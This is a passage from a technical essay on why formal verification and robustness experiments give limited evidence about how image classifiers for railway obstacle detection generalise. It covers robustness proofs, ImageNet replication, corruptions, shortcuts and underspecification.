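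Every neuron whose input could be either positive or negative may need such a split, so 30 of them can lead to more than a billion cases. Ostrovsky and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so no known method is fast in all cases. Verifiers therefore try to avoid splits. Many bound each neuron by linear functions of the inputs, which preserves some of the connections that intervals lose, and split only where these bounds are inconclusive. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs that do this on graphics processors performed best this year.

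### Local robustness

Most proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if it gives the same answer for every image within a stated distance. Usually, all pixel values may change at once, each by at most ε. With 8-bit images, an ε of 2/255 allows each value to move up to two brightness steps in either direction.

This property can be stated without a formula that describes a person or a tree. Huang and colleagues assume that the user can choose a region around an image in which people would give every image the same label. The verifier then only has to check that the network's answer stays the same throughout that region.

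The regions contain far more images than anyone could test. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an ε of 2/255 lets each value take up to five levels, so the region around one image contains up to 5^3,072 (about 10^2,147) images.

One set of problems in the competition uses networks that developers trained specifically to be easy to verify. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

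| Images and network | ε | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Training a network for verifiability lowers its accuracy. The ResNet-50 network in the earlier table on generalisation bounds classified 95.7% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 57.2% for the network trained for an ε of 8/255. The verifier could prove the latter network robust on only about a third of the test images.

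α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is impressive, but the people who proposed the problems had often simplified the networks. The vision transformers have two or three layers and about 70,000 weights, whereas large image networks can have hundreds of millions. The object detector, which is the closest to a railway's needs, takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, and its developers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. The largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million weights and takes full-size colour images, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change.

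Verifiers can also contain mistakes. Eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer and another program had 94. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that can be checked independently. They also point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers when they run a network. If an output is very close to the point where the classification changes, a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the network running on the train.

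### Why proofs around test images do not add up

A proof of local robustness covers an enormous number of pixel arrays, but these may not include the next photograph. Suppose a camera takes two small photographs of a still scene, each with 3,072 values, and the sensor noise in each value is independent with a standard deviation of one brightness step. The chance that every value in the second photograph is within two steps of the corresponding value in the first is less than one in 10^100. A proof with an ε of 2/255 around the first photograph would therefore almost certainly not cover the second.

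With an ε of 8/255, the proof would cover nearly every repeat of this photograph. But once the train has moved a few metres, the edges of objects fall on different pixels, and many pixel values change by much more than eight steps. Covering all the images a train might record would require proofs around a very large number of them. At the lowest estimate of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension, dividing each variable into five parts gave 1.5 × 10^18 cells. At one second per cell, the proofs would take about 47 billion years.

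No classifier that uses at least two labels can be locally robust at every pixel array. Changing each pixel value by at most one brightness step per round can turn a photograph with an obstacle into one without in at most 255 rounds. If the network were locally robust at every array along the way, with an ε of 1/255, it would give both photographs the same label. Failures of robustness are harmless if they happen only at arrays that no camera would record, but checking that requires a description of the arrays that a camera could record.

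A network can also be robust without being correct. If it overlooks a person in a test image, a proof of local robustness only shows that it also overlooks the person in every image in the surrounding region. Developers can rule this out by checking that the network classifies the central image correctly, but the region may still contain images for which that label is wrong. Suppose a distant person is at most eight brightness steps darker than the track behind them at any point. With an ε of 8/255, the region includes an image in which the person has the same brightness as the track and is invisible. Local robustness would still require the network to report an obstacle in that image.

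These proofs do not give an error rate either. In *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) note that a yes-or-no answer does not show what share of inputs violate the property. They treat the input as random, assume that its mean and covariance are known, and use these to construct an ellipsoid that contains the input with probability at least p. If every point in the ellipsoid leads to a safe output, the output is safe with probability at least p.

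The method is designed for inputs with random noise, and it is hard to see how it could cover everything a train's camera records. If only the mean and covariance of n input values are known, the ellipsoid extends √(n/(1 − p)) standard deviations from the mean. For 150,528 pixel values and p = 0.9999, the ellipsoid extends about 38,800 standard deviations and allows practically every pixel to have any brightness. Someone would also have to estimate the mean and covariance from sample images.

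### Aircraft networks with a few inputs

Proofs can cover a whole input space if the network has only a few inputs. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. The competition uses 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons, and ten properties that describe sensible advice. In another set of problems, verifiers must prove safety properties of control systems with two to six state variables, for every state within stated limits.

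*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* requires the system to match a table of correct advice at every point of a grid, not just to satisfy selected properties. The paper uses two simplified open-source systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. The turning system, HCAS, has 40 networks, each of which takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading as inputs. On the grid, these inputs have 32, 41 and 41 possible values, which gives 53,792 points per network.

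The system stores a correction wherever a network's advice differs from the table's. The networks for HCAS agree with the table at 99.65% of points on average, and those for the climbing system, VCAS, at 97.77%. The networks and corrections together take up 4.8 megabytes for HCAS and 223 megabytes for VCAS, whereas a table for the full system would need at least 4 gigabytes. Developers could use a much less accurate network and still get the right advice at every grid point, but they would have to store more corrections.

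| System or image | Number of possible inputs |
|---|---|
| HCAS, all 40 networks | 2.2 million |
| VCAS, all 9 networks | 36.5 million |
| Full ACAS Xu, estimate for one part of the system | 1.2 billion |
| Black-and-white image, 32 × 32 pixels, no greys | 10^308 |
| Colour image, 224 × 224 pixels | 10^362,507 |

At the speeds measured in the paper, checking all the HCAS points would take under a minute, and checking all the VCAS points would take about half an hour. Even the tiny black-and-white image has far too many versions to check one by one.

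The guarantee applies only to the grid points. In operation, the system rounds the actual state to the nearest point and looks up or calculates the advice for that point. It therefore never runs a network on an unchecked input, but whether the advice is also right for the actual state depends on how fine the grid is. In an earlier version, Mathieu Damour and colleagues (2021) instead divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. If a verifier could not confirm this, the system used the table for the whole box.

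Neither version relies on generalisation. The 2026 version's developers trained and tested the networks on the same complete table and describe the task as compressing known data.

### A proof about an Audi steering network

Cheng and colleagues tried to prove a property of real camera images without listing the images. They trained a characterizer, a second network that recognises whether the road bends to the right, and assumed that it generalises perfectly. The characterizer let them express the property, but verifying a large image network from the pixels onwards was still infeasible.

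They avoided this by connecting the characterizer to a layer close to the output of the steering network. The characterizer receives only the values of the neurons in that layer, which the rest of the steering network also uses to calculate where the car should go. Every image produces some combination of these values, so if no combination makes the characterizer output 1 and the steering network steer far to the left, no image does either. The verifier can therefore ignore the pixels and all the earlier layers.

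The verifier still needs limits on the neuron values it checks, because without them it will probably find combinations that no real image produces. Bounds calculated from the full range of pixel values, as in the two-pixel example, are reliable but too wide. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the training images through the network and recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the verifier checks only values in that range.

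Ostrovsky and colleagues also simplify networks by replacing some of the earlier neurons with bounded inputs. They calculate the bounds from the input region, so a proof for the simplified network also holds for the original. Bounds from training images do not guarantee this, because a new image may produce a value outside them. Cheng and colleagues' proof therefore holds only while values stay within their recorded ranges, and a runtime monitor has to warn the car when one does not.

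Separate ranges for each neuron were often too loose. Suppose three training images give two neurons, a and b, the values (0, 0.1), (0.3, 0.35) and (0.6, 0.55). The network steers left by a − b, and anything above 0.3 is dangerous. The separate ranges allow a to be 0.6 while b is 0.1, so a − b could be 0.5 and the proof fails. But in the training images the two values rise together, and a − b is never above 0.05. If developers also record the range of this difference, the proof succeeds. Cheng and colleagues recorded these ranges for neighbouring neurons.

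Recording more ranges produces more warnings. If 100,000 training images were a random sample from real use, a new image would have at most a 2 in 100,001 chance of falling outside any particular neuron's range. With 100 neurons and 99 differences, the chance that at least one value is out of range could be up to 0.4%. Such images do not invalidate the proof, but the car needs a safe way to respond to them.

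The training images came from one section of the A9 motorway in Germany, in varying weather and from different lanes. Using these images, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right, conditional on the monitor and on perfect generalisation. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and they suspect that this is because of a weakness in the network itself.

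For some other properties, they could not train a useful characterizer. One trained to recognise vehicles in the adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They attribute this to the steering network discarding information that it does not need for its output, so the layers near the output may no longer contain information about these vehicles. Developers could connect the characterizer to an earlier layer, which probably contains more information, but the verifier would then have to analyse more of the network.

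### What the proof leaves out

If the characterizer makes mistakes, there are four possible cases. Cheng and colleagues give each a probability, for which the table uses invented figures:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer outputs 1 | α = 0.19 | β = 0.02 |
| Characterizer outputs 0 | γ = 0.01 | 0.78 |

The proof covers all inputs for which the characterizer outputs 1. These include the inputs counted in β, which do not need to be covered, but including them does no harm. When the road does not bend right and the characterizer outputs 0, the property does not apply. The proof leaves out the bends that the characterizer misses, which are counted in γ, so the guarantee weakens to 1 − γ, or 99% here. Cheng and colleagues also require the steering network to behave safely on any training images where the characterizer misses a bend, which developers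 can check directly.

A 99% guarantee can leave out far more than 1% of the images that have the property. In the table, right-hand bends make up 20% of all images, and the bends that the characterizer misses make up 1% of all images, so it misses one bend in twenty. The difference is even greater for rare properties. If one image in a thousand shows an obstacle, a characterizer that never recognises an obstacle has a γ of 0.001. The guarantee is then 99.9%, although the proof covers no images of obstacles.

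No verifier can calculate γ, because it depends on which images show a right-hand bend, which only people can decide, and on how often those images occur in use. Developers must therefore estimate it from a sample. To exclude values of 1 in 10,000 or more at 95% confidence, they need 29,956 independent, representative and correctly labelled images in which the characterizer misses no bend. The proof thus depends on the same kind of test used to estimate an ordinary error rate, with the same problems of correlated frames, wrong labels and unknown proportions.

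Developers could also use these 29,956 images to test the steering network directly. If it never steers far to the left in a right-hand bend, they can rule out the same rate of dangerous outputs without a characterizer or a proof. This direct test is easier to pass because, if the proof is valid and the monitor gives no warning, the network can fail only on images that the characterizer misses, and it may well handle many of those correctly.

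Unlike the test result, the proof holds for images that the characterizer recognises and the monitor accepts, however often those images occur. If the car moves to a road with many more bends, developers would have to estimate γ again, but the proof for the recognised bends would still be valid.

This advantage would be much smaller for obstacle detection. Suppose developers want to prove that a detector reports an obstacle whenever a person is on the track, and they connect a characterizer for "person on the track" to the detector's last layers. If the detector misses a person in dark clothing, the values in these layers probably look like those for an empty track. The characterizer receives the same values, so it will probably miss the person too, and the proof will leave out the images on which the detector fails. In the extreme case, the characterizer could be a copy of the detector's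 own final layers. The proof would then succeed for any detector, however bad, and γ would equal the probability that a person is present and the detector misses them.

### Describing images through the scene

Later work has tried to define sets of images by the scenes they show. Yang and Rinard did this for their toy road with an exact description of the camera. For more realistic images, developers can train a generative model, a network that produces an image from a few numbers. They then feed its output into the network they want to check and verify the two as one network.

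One network in the competition steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. A generative model produces the images from four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that account for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a verifier can cover a whole range of positions at once. The images don't need labels, because the position is one of the inputs.

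The proof covers only images that the generative model can produce, so if the model cannot produce an image of a fallen tree, the proof does not cover fallen trees. With four inputs, the model's images form a set of at most four dimensions, while estimates of the dimension of sets of ordinary photographs start in the twenties. An image may also not match the inputs that produced it. In another set of problems, a generative model produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate agrees with the requested distance. The developers trained the two networks together, so both could be wrong in the same way, and only a comparison with real photographs would reveal the error.

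The competition also includes the MetaRoom problems, which do not use a generative model. They use three-dimensional scans of indoor scenes to calculate how each pixel changes when the camera moves. The verifier then considers every image whose pixels stay within the resulting ranges. This gives the region a physical meaning, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre, which a train travelling at 120 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

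Sayan Mitra and colleagues have developed perception contracts, which state how far the output of the perception system may differ from the true situation. A contract does not describe the images themselves. Engineers then prove that the rest of the system is safe as long as the perception system keeps to the contract.

For a train, the contract might require the system to report any obstacle on the track within five seconds of the train coming within 1,000 metres of it. At 120 km/h, the train travels 167 metres in five seconds. If it then brakes at 0.7 metres per second squared, it needs another 794 metres to stop, so it stops after 961 metres, short of the obstacle. This part of the argument relies on mechanics and requires no assumptions about images.

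The contract is also easier to meet than perfect generalisation, because the classifier may miss the obstacle in many individual frames as long as the system reports it in time. But no proof about braking can establish that the perception system meets the contract on real images. Engineers still have to test this on independent encounters with obstacles, and the 3/p rule gives the number needed.

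## Experiments that change the images

A verifier can handle only precisely described changes, such as changes to each pixel value within a set limit. Nobody has a precise description of dirt on a lens or an unfamiliar background, but researchers can measure the effects of such changes by comparing a trained network's results on two sets of images that, ideally, differ in only one respect. Most of these experiments use ImageNet because many networks trained on it are publicly available.

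### A new test set made by the old recipe

The mildest change is to replace the test images with new ones of the same kind. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure used to build ImageNet's validation set. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and about the same years, and paid online workers to pick the ones that showed a given class. At least ten workers looked at each image. The share who picked it is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows the class. Recht and colleagues measured the frequencies of original validation images in the same tasks, then chose 10,000 new images with similar frequencies.

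All the networks tested did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The most accurate one fell from 82.9% to 72.2% accuracy. For CIFAR-10, the best network's accuracy fell from 98.4% on the original test images to 95.5% on 2,000 new ones.

Chance cannot explain the drop on ImageNet, because the random error with 10,000 images is only about one percentage point. Reuse of the old test set might explain it, since developers had compared networks on it for years. But in that case the newest networks should have lost the most, and they lost the least. Across all the networks,

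new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

so each point gained on the old images went with slightly more than one point on the new ones. Recht and colleagues therefore think that the new images are a little harder. They concede that reuse could have inflated every network's old score by the same amount, which this comparison would not reveal.

They also built two easier test sets from the same pool of photographs:

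| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies similar to the original set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Only images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs of the same classes, yet average accuracy varies by about 14 points.

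Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that most of the original drop came from a statistical bias in matching the frequencies. Ten votes give only a noisy estimate of an image's frequency. Suppose 90% of workers would pick a clear image and 60% an unclear one. If 80% of the original images are clear but only 30% of the new candidates are, then among images with eight votes out of ten, about 86% of the originals are clear, compared with 41% of the new ones. The new group is therefore harder, even though its measured frequency is the same. After remeasuring the frequencies and correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not account for 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

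Even 3.6 points is a large difference for a safety argument. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.55 points for a test set of 50,000 images, so an error limit calculated from the old images would not have held for the new ones.

The gap has narrowed since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several recent networks by keeping their weights fixed and training only a simple final layer on ImageNet. The most accurate, Perception Encoder, gets 89.3% of the old images right and 81.6% of the new ones, compared with the 78.9% predicted by the formula above. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports the same 89.3% on the old images for a newer network.

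### Noise, blur and snow

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which degrades the ImageNet validation images without changing the objects in them. A program adds noise, blur, artificial weather or digital faults. It applies 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, producing 75 versions of each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that robustness relative to ordinary accuracy had hardly changed from AlexNet to the later ResNet networks.

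Changing the images could reduce accuracy severely. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested ResNet-50 networks that classified 75.9% of unchanged images correctly, but only 10.0% under the strongest motion blur. BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger image collection, classified 51.5% correctly under the same blur. *DINOv3* reports an error score of 19.6 on ImageNet-C for its own network (lower is better), against 22.7 to 40.0 for the other recent networks compared.

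Part of this improvement may come from the training data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of web images, and easily found pictures with the kinds of noise, blur and weather used in ImageNet-C. A network trained on such a collection has already seen these corruptions, so a good result on ImageNet-C does not show that it can handle unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues therefore invented six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. One covers parts of the photograph with pieces of other images ("Stickers"), and another rebuilds it as a mosaic of small pictures. They applied each distortion at five strengths to photographs in 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat", and tested 58 networks. The table shows the results for one large network, before and after further training on images with the same distortions:

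| Images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |

The scores after further training show that the distorted images still contained much of the information needed to classify them. Before that training, the network had failed to use this information, although it classified the unchanged photographs almost perfectly.

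These averages include images that are meant to be nearly impossible. Li and colleagues set the highest distortion strengths so that either people or an ordinary network would have to guess. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best networks matched or beat the best person on most distortions, although people had been far ahead a few years earlier. But networks and people often made mistakes on different images, so a network with a human-like error rate may still miss something that any train driver would see.

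*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes researchers who argue that ImageNet-C makes networks look worse than they are, because it tests them on each corrupted image as if they had seen no others like it. A camera in fog for an hour has recorded thousands of foggy images, and a system could adapt to them.

### Unusual viewpoints

People usually photograph a chair upright, from the front and in a tidy room. For ObjectNet, Andrei Barbu and colleagues paid workers to photograph household objects with a mobile app, varying the rotation, viewpoint and background. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the collection has 50,000 images in 313 categories. Of these categories, 113, containing 18,574 images, also occur in ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet scored about 40–45% lower on ObjectNet.

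*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) raises the objection that many of the photographs show several things, while the networks can give only one answer per image. A network is marked wrong if it names the table instead of the teapot on it. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that classifying the object in isolation makes the drop in accuracy substantially smaller. But cutting out the object also removes the background, so this result does not separate the effect of clutter from that of an unfamiliar setting.

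ObjectNet is where recent networks have improved most. The ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues tested got 25.9% right. *DINOv3* gives these figures for recent networks:

| Network | ImageNet | New ImageNet test set | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-DINO | 85.9% | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 79.5% | 66.4% |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 81.4% | 79.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 81.6% | 78.6% |
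| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 81.6% | 80.2% |

Accuracy on the new ImageNet test set rises with accuracy on the old one, but accuracy on ObjectNet is less predictable. Web-DINO does worse than DINOv2 on ImageNet but better on ObjectNet. DINOv3 scores 1.1 points higher than DINOv2 on ImageNet and 12.6 points higher on ObjectNet. An ordinary test score is therefore a poor guide to how well a network classifies objects seen from unusual viewpoints. The ObjectNet scores may overstate the networks' accuracy, since *Perception Encoder* (2025) notes that the usual score covers a reduced set of classes.

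Photographers choose positions that a person can comfortably reach. *Objaverse* (2022) removes this limit by rendering three-dimensional models of objects from 12 random directions each. Networks did far worse on a random view than when classifying any one of the 12 views correctly was enough. An overturned car or a person lying between the rails might be just as unfamiliar to a network used on a railway.

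### Small deliberate perturbations

An attacker creates an adversarial example by working out whether to raise or lower each pixel value to push the network towards a wrong answer, then shifting every value slightly in that direction.

A simple calculation shows why this can work when random noise does not. Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour image, and each weight is either +w or −w. If random noise changes every value by +ε or −ε, most of the effects cancel, and the sum typically changes by about √150,528 × εw, or 388εw. If the attacker chooses the sign of each change to match the weight, nothing cancels and the sum changes by 150,528εw, which is 388 times as much. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites work showing that a network can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to attacks.

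The main defence is adversarial training, in which developers generate such images and train the network to classify them correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 networks trained this way, from a public leaderboard that tests them with a standard set of attacks. The most robust ImageNet network classified 78.80% of ordinary images correctly. When the attacks could change each pixel value by up to 4/255, its accuracy fell to 62.12%, so the attacks succeeded on about a fifth of the images it had classified correctly. On CIFAR-10, the best network classified 93.6% of ordinary images correctly, and 75.28% under attacks with a limit of 8/255. The accuracies under attack are optimistic in one respect, because a failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists.

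Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Bunzel's comparison, the best ImageNet network trained without it reaches 91.0%, 12.2 points more than the most robust network. Robust networks score 8.5 points lower on average than ordinary networks of the same architecture. They have become more accurate since 2019, but the leaderboard has no entries from after 2024, so it doesn't include the strongest networks of 2025 and 2026.

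Robustness to attacks does not necessarily help with other changes to the images. Recht and colleagues tested one adversarially trained network on their new CIFAR-10 images, and it lost about as much accuracy as expected from its accuracy on the old images.

Sensor noise will practically never match the pattern an attacker would choose. Without an attacker, adversarial images therefore add almost nothing to the generalisation error of a railway's classifier, though they still count against a claim that it classifies every image correctly.

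### Backgrounds and other shortcuts

A network learns whatever features help it reproduce the training labels. Some of these may merely accompany the object, and researchers call them shortcuts. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks predicted the diagnosis well in the collected images, but they would be missing if the network were used before a doctor had examined the patient.

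In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) measured how much ImageNet networks rely on backgrounds. They cut the objects out of photographs and filled the holes to match the surroundings, producing 1,137 images of backgrounds alone. Six representative networks still identified the missing object correctly 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing among 1,000 classes. When the researchers showed the object alone, on black, white or random noise, accuracy was 12 to 16 percentage points lower than on the original photographs.

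Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes. They ranked how related two classes are by comparing the last-layer weights that ten trained classifiers use for each class. Accuracy fell steadily as the object and background became less related, and the drop from the most to the least related pairs was about 9 to 19 points across 35 networks. The effect reversed on a minority of backgrounds, mostly scenes with human-made surroundings. The curves looked different when the classes were ranked by the meanings of their names, so the steady decline applies to similarity measured from classifier weights.

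Bersch and colleagues examined a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and combines information from all of them. In some misclassified images, many patches indicated the correct object, but the final answer was based on the background. A correction based on the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 percentage points on the images used to develop it.

An obstacle detector could learn a similar shortcut. If most people in its training images stand at level crossings, the network may rely partly on the crossing to detect a person. Test images from the same crossings would not reveal this, and the network might be worse at detecting somebody walking along open track.

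### Networks with equal accuracy

In the skin cancer example, the training data favour the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues are more concerned with cases where the data fit the shortcut and the intended solution equally well. Suppose everyone in the training and test images wears a reflective vest. A network that detects vests and one that detects people will both get every image right, so training could produce either one. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many networks that do equally well on ordinary test images but behave differently elsewhere.

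To find out whether this happens in practice, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. They also made 30 versions of BiT that shared the same initial training and differed only in the random choices and starting weights used in the final training on ImageNet. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets. The corruptions are at their highest strength.

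| Test images | 50 ResNet-50 networks | 30 BiT networks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unchanged | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 networks have almost the same accuracy on unchanged images. On pixelated images, about 95% of the networks score between 15% and 24%, if their scores follow a bell curve. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a network's accuracy on unchanged images and its accuracy on corrupted ones, so developers could not have used the ordinary test to pick the networks that do better on corrupted images.

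Networks with similar average scores can also fail on different images. On average, two of the ResNet-50 networks gave different answers on 16.0% of the ImageNet images and 50.9% of the ObjectNet images. Better initial training reduced these figures to 6.4% and 25.3% for BiT.

The same problem appeared in a medical system intended for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, again with different random choices. The versions varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test images. The sample from that camera type was smaller, but its size could not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007).

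A safety argument therefore cannot use results from one trained network as evidence about another, even if both come from the same program and data and have the same test accuracy. Developers who retrain a network have to repeat the tests with changed images as well as the ordinary tests. They could train 50 networks and keep the one that performs best on pixelated images, but it might be no better than the others under motion blur. D'Amour and colleagues also found no clear correlation between networks' performance on different corruptions.

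### Weather, places and cameras

Studies of transport systems also find large losses, but their size depends on the object, so an average over all objects would hide the differences. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares driving detectors across weather and lighting conditions. In several snow and night cases, performance on trucks fell by more than 80% from its clear-weather level. For pedestrians, the loss was typically below 15% in fog and snow, and larger in rain and at night.

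Rain can also affect the camera itself. *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (2026) reports that, in a small outdoor test, the pedestrian detection rate was 100% in dry weather and 8.3% in rain. With a device that blows air across the lens, the rate in rain rose to 41.6%. The device recovered a little over a third of the loss without any change to the network.

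Not every loss of this kind is a failure to generalise, because bad weather can remove the information that a classifier needs. A standard model of fog, which researchers use to add it to clear photographs, calculates each pixel value as

t × (value without fog) + (1 − t) × (brightness of the fog)

where t is the share of light that reaches the camera from the object. Suppose this share halves every 100 metres. An object 300 metres away keeps an eighth of its contrast, and one 1,000 metres away keeps about a thousandth. In an 8-bit image, even a black object against a white background would then differ from it by only a quarter of a brightness step. The camera would record no difference, and no classifier could find the object. The contract in the previous section, which requires a report within five seconds of coming within 1,000 metres, would be impossible to meet in such fog. The railway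 would have to slow the train down, use another sensor or exclude the fog from its ODD.

Where the information survives, testers still need enough real images to measure the loss. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a standard test set of real fog, has only 101 images. If each contained one obstacle and a detector missed none, the result would rule out only miss rates above about 3%. The paper also notes that studies usually report an average over many confidence thresholds, the levels above which a detector reports an object. An engineer needs the miss rate at the threshold the vehicle will use.

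The number of images can be misleading when an experiment tests new locations. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) covers a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Pictures of one runway are so similar that a random split would put near-copies of the training images into the validation set. The developers therefore trained on 6,410 images of 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images of five others. For estimating performance on new runways, the sample size is five. Even if those five were chosen at random and the network handled them all perfectly, the result would only rule out failure on more than 45% of runways. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes experiments on the same task that leave out one source of images at a time during training, to find out how much a network depends on the program that generated its pictures.

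The effect of a different camera position is harder to isolate, because two vehicles with different cameras usually drive in different places, and comparing their images mixes both changes. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) avoids this by simulating identical scenes with 14 camera arrangements, and *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) does the same with two. In *Scaling Datasets for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent, and Multi-Domain Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2026), which also uses generated images, detectors trained on views from vehicles did worse on views from fixed roadside cameras, although the kinds of object were the same. A railway makes a similar change when it mounts its tested camera on a different type of locomotive.

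There is less evidence for rail than for driving. Sahu and Carlan's experiment, for example, used artificial fog. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) finds that the public rail datasets contain data from few types of sensor and are hardly sufficient to train complex perception systems. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) adds that users often have to filter the data and split them into training and test sets themselves, which makes results hard to compare.

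### What the improved results can support

On an optimistic reading, these experiments suggest that better networks generalise better, even to changes their developers never considered. Recht and colleagues' results support this reading, since the networks with the highest accuracy on the old images also did best on the new ones. The results on ObjectNet support it too, and those on the distortions in *LAION-C* are stronger evidence because the networks had probably never seen such distortions. If this reading is right, developers don't need to foresee every change, because training larger networks on more varied images will also reduce errors in situations that nobody has listed.

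The trend is clearest when the networks differ a lot in accuracy. Late in a project, developers usually have to choose among networks with nearly equal accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues found that, among such networks, accuracy on ordinary test images was almost no help in predicting accuracy on corrupted ones.

Some progress may also come from training on the test images. Recht and colleagues took their photographs from a public website, so a large collection of web images could contain some of them. To prevent this, ObjectNet's licence forbids tuning a network on its images and requires anyone who posts an image on the web to keep a one-pixel red border around it. Nobody can be sure that every developer has complied.

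If a network copes with fog because it trained on thousands of foggy images, that is good for a train that runs in fog. But the result is evidence about fog, and doesn't show how the network would handle a kind of change that its training didn't include.

The strongest general-purpose models also do worse on some altered tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) tests them on standard and shifted versions of visual puzzles, such as counting points and completing jigsaws. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.6% on the standard version and 80.6% on the shifted one, and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 71.3% and 48.7%. These puzzles are not image classification tasks. The models also had no special training on either version, so their scores may be lower because the shifted puzzles are harder.

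One failure within the ODD refutes a claim of perfect generalisation, but success on all 75 versions of ImageNet-C would not prove it, even for images with the same corruptions. Rain and motion blur can occur together, for example, and ImageNet-C's 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths allow 2,625 combinations of two different kinds. Each experiment also covers only changes that its designers thought of, and Li and colleagues found new failures by testing six more.

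Developers can use such failures to add training images, improve the hardware or narrow the ODD. Afterwards, the same test no longer measures how the network handles unforeseen changes, so someone else has to devise new ones and keep them secret from the developers. If an independent tester could draw 15 kinds of change at random from all those that might occur, and the network handled every one, the result would rule out only failure on more than about 18% of kinds, by the same calculation as for test images. Nobody has a complete list of possible changes to draw from, so a real test cannot support even that limit.

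## What failure-free operation can show

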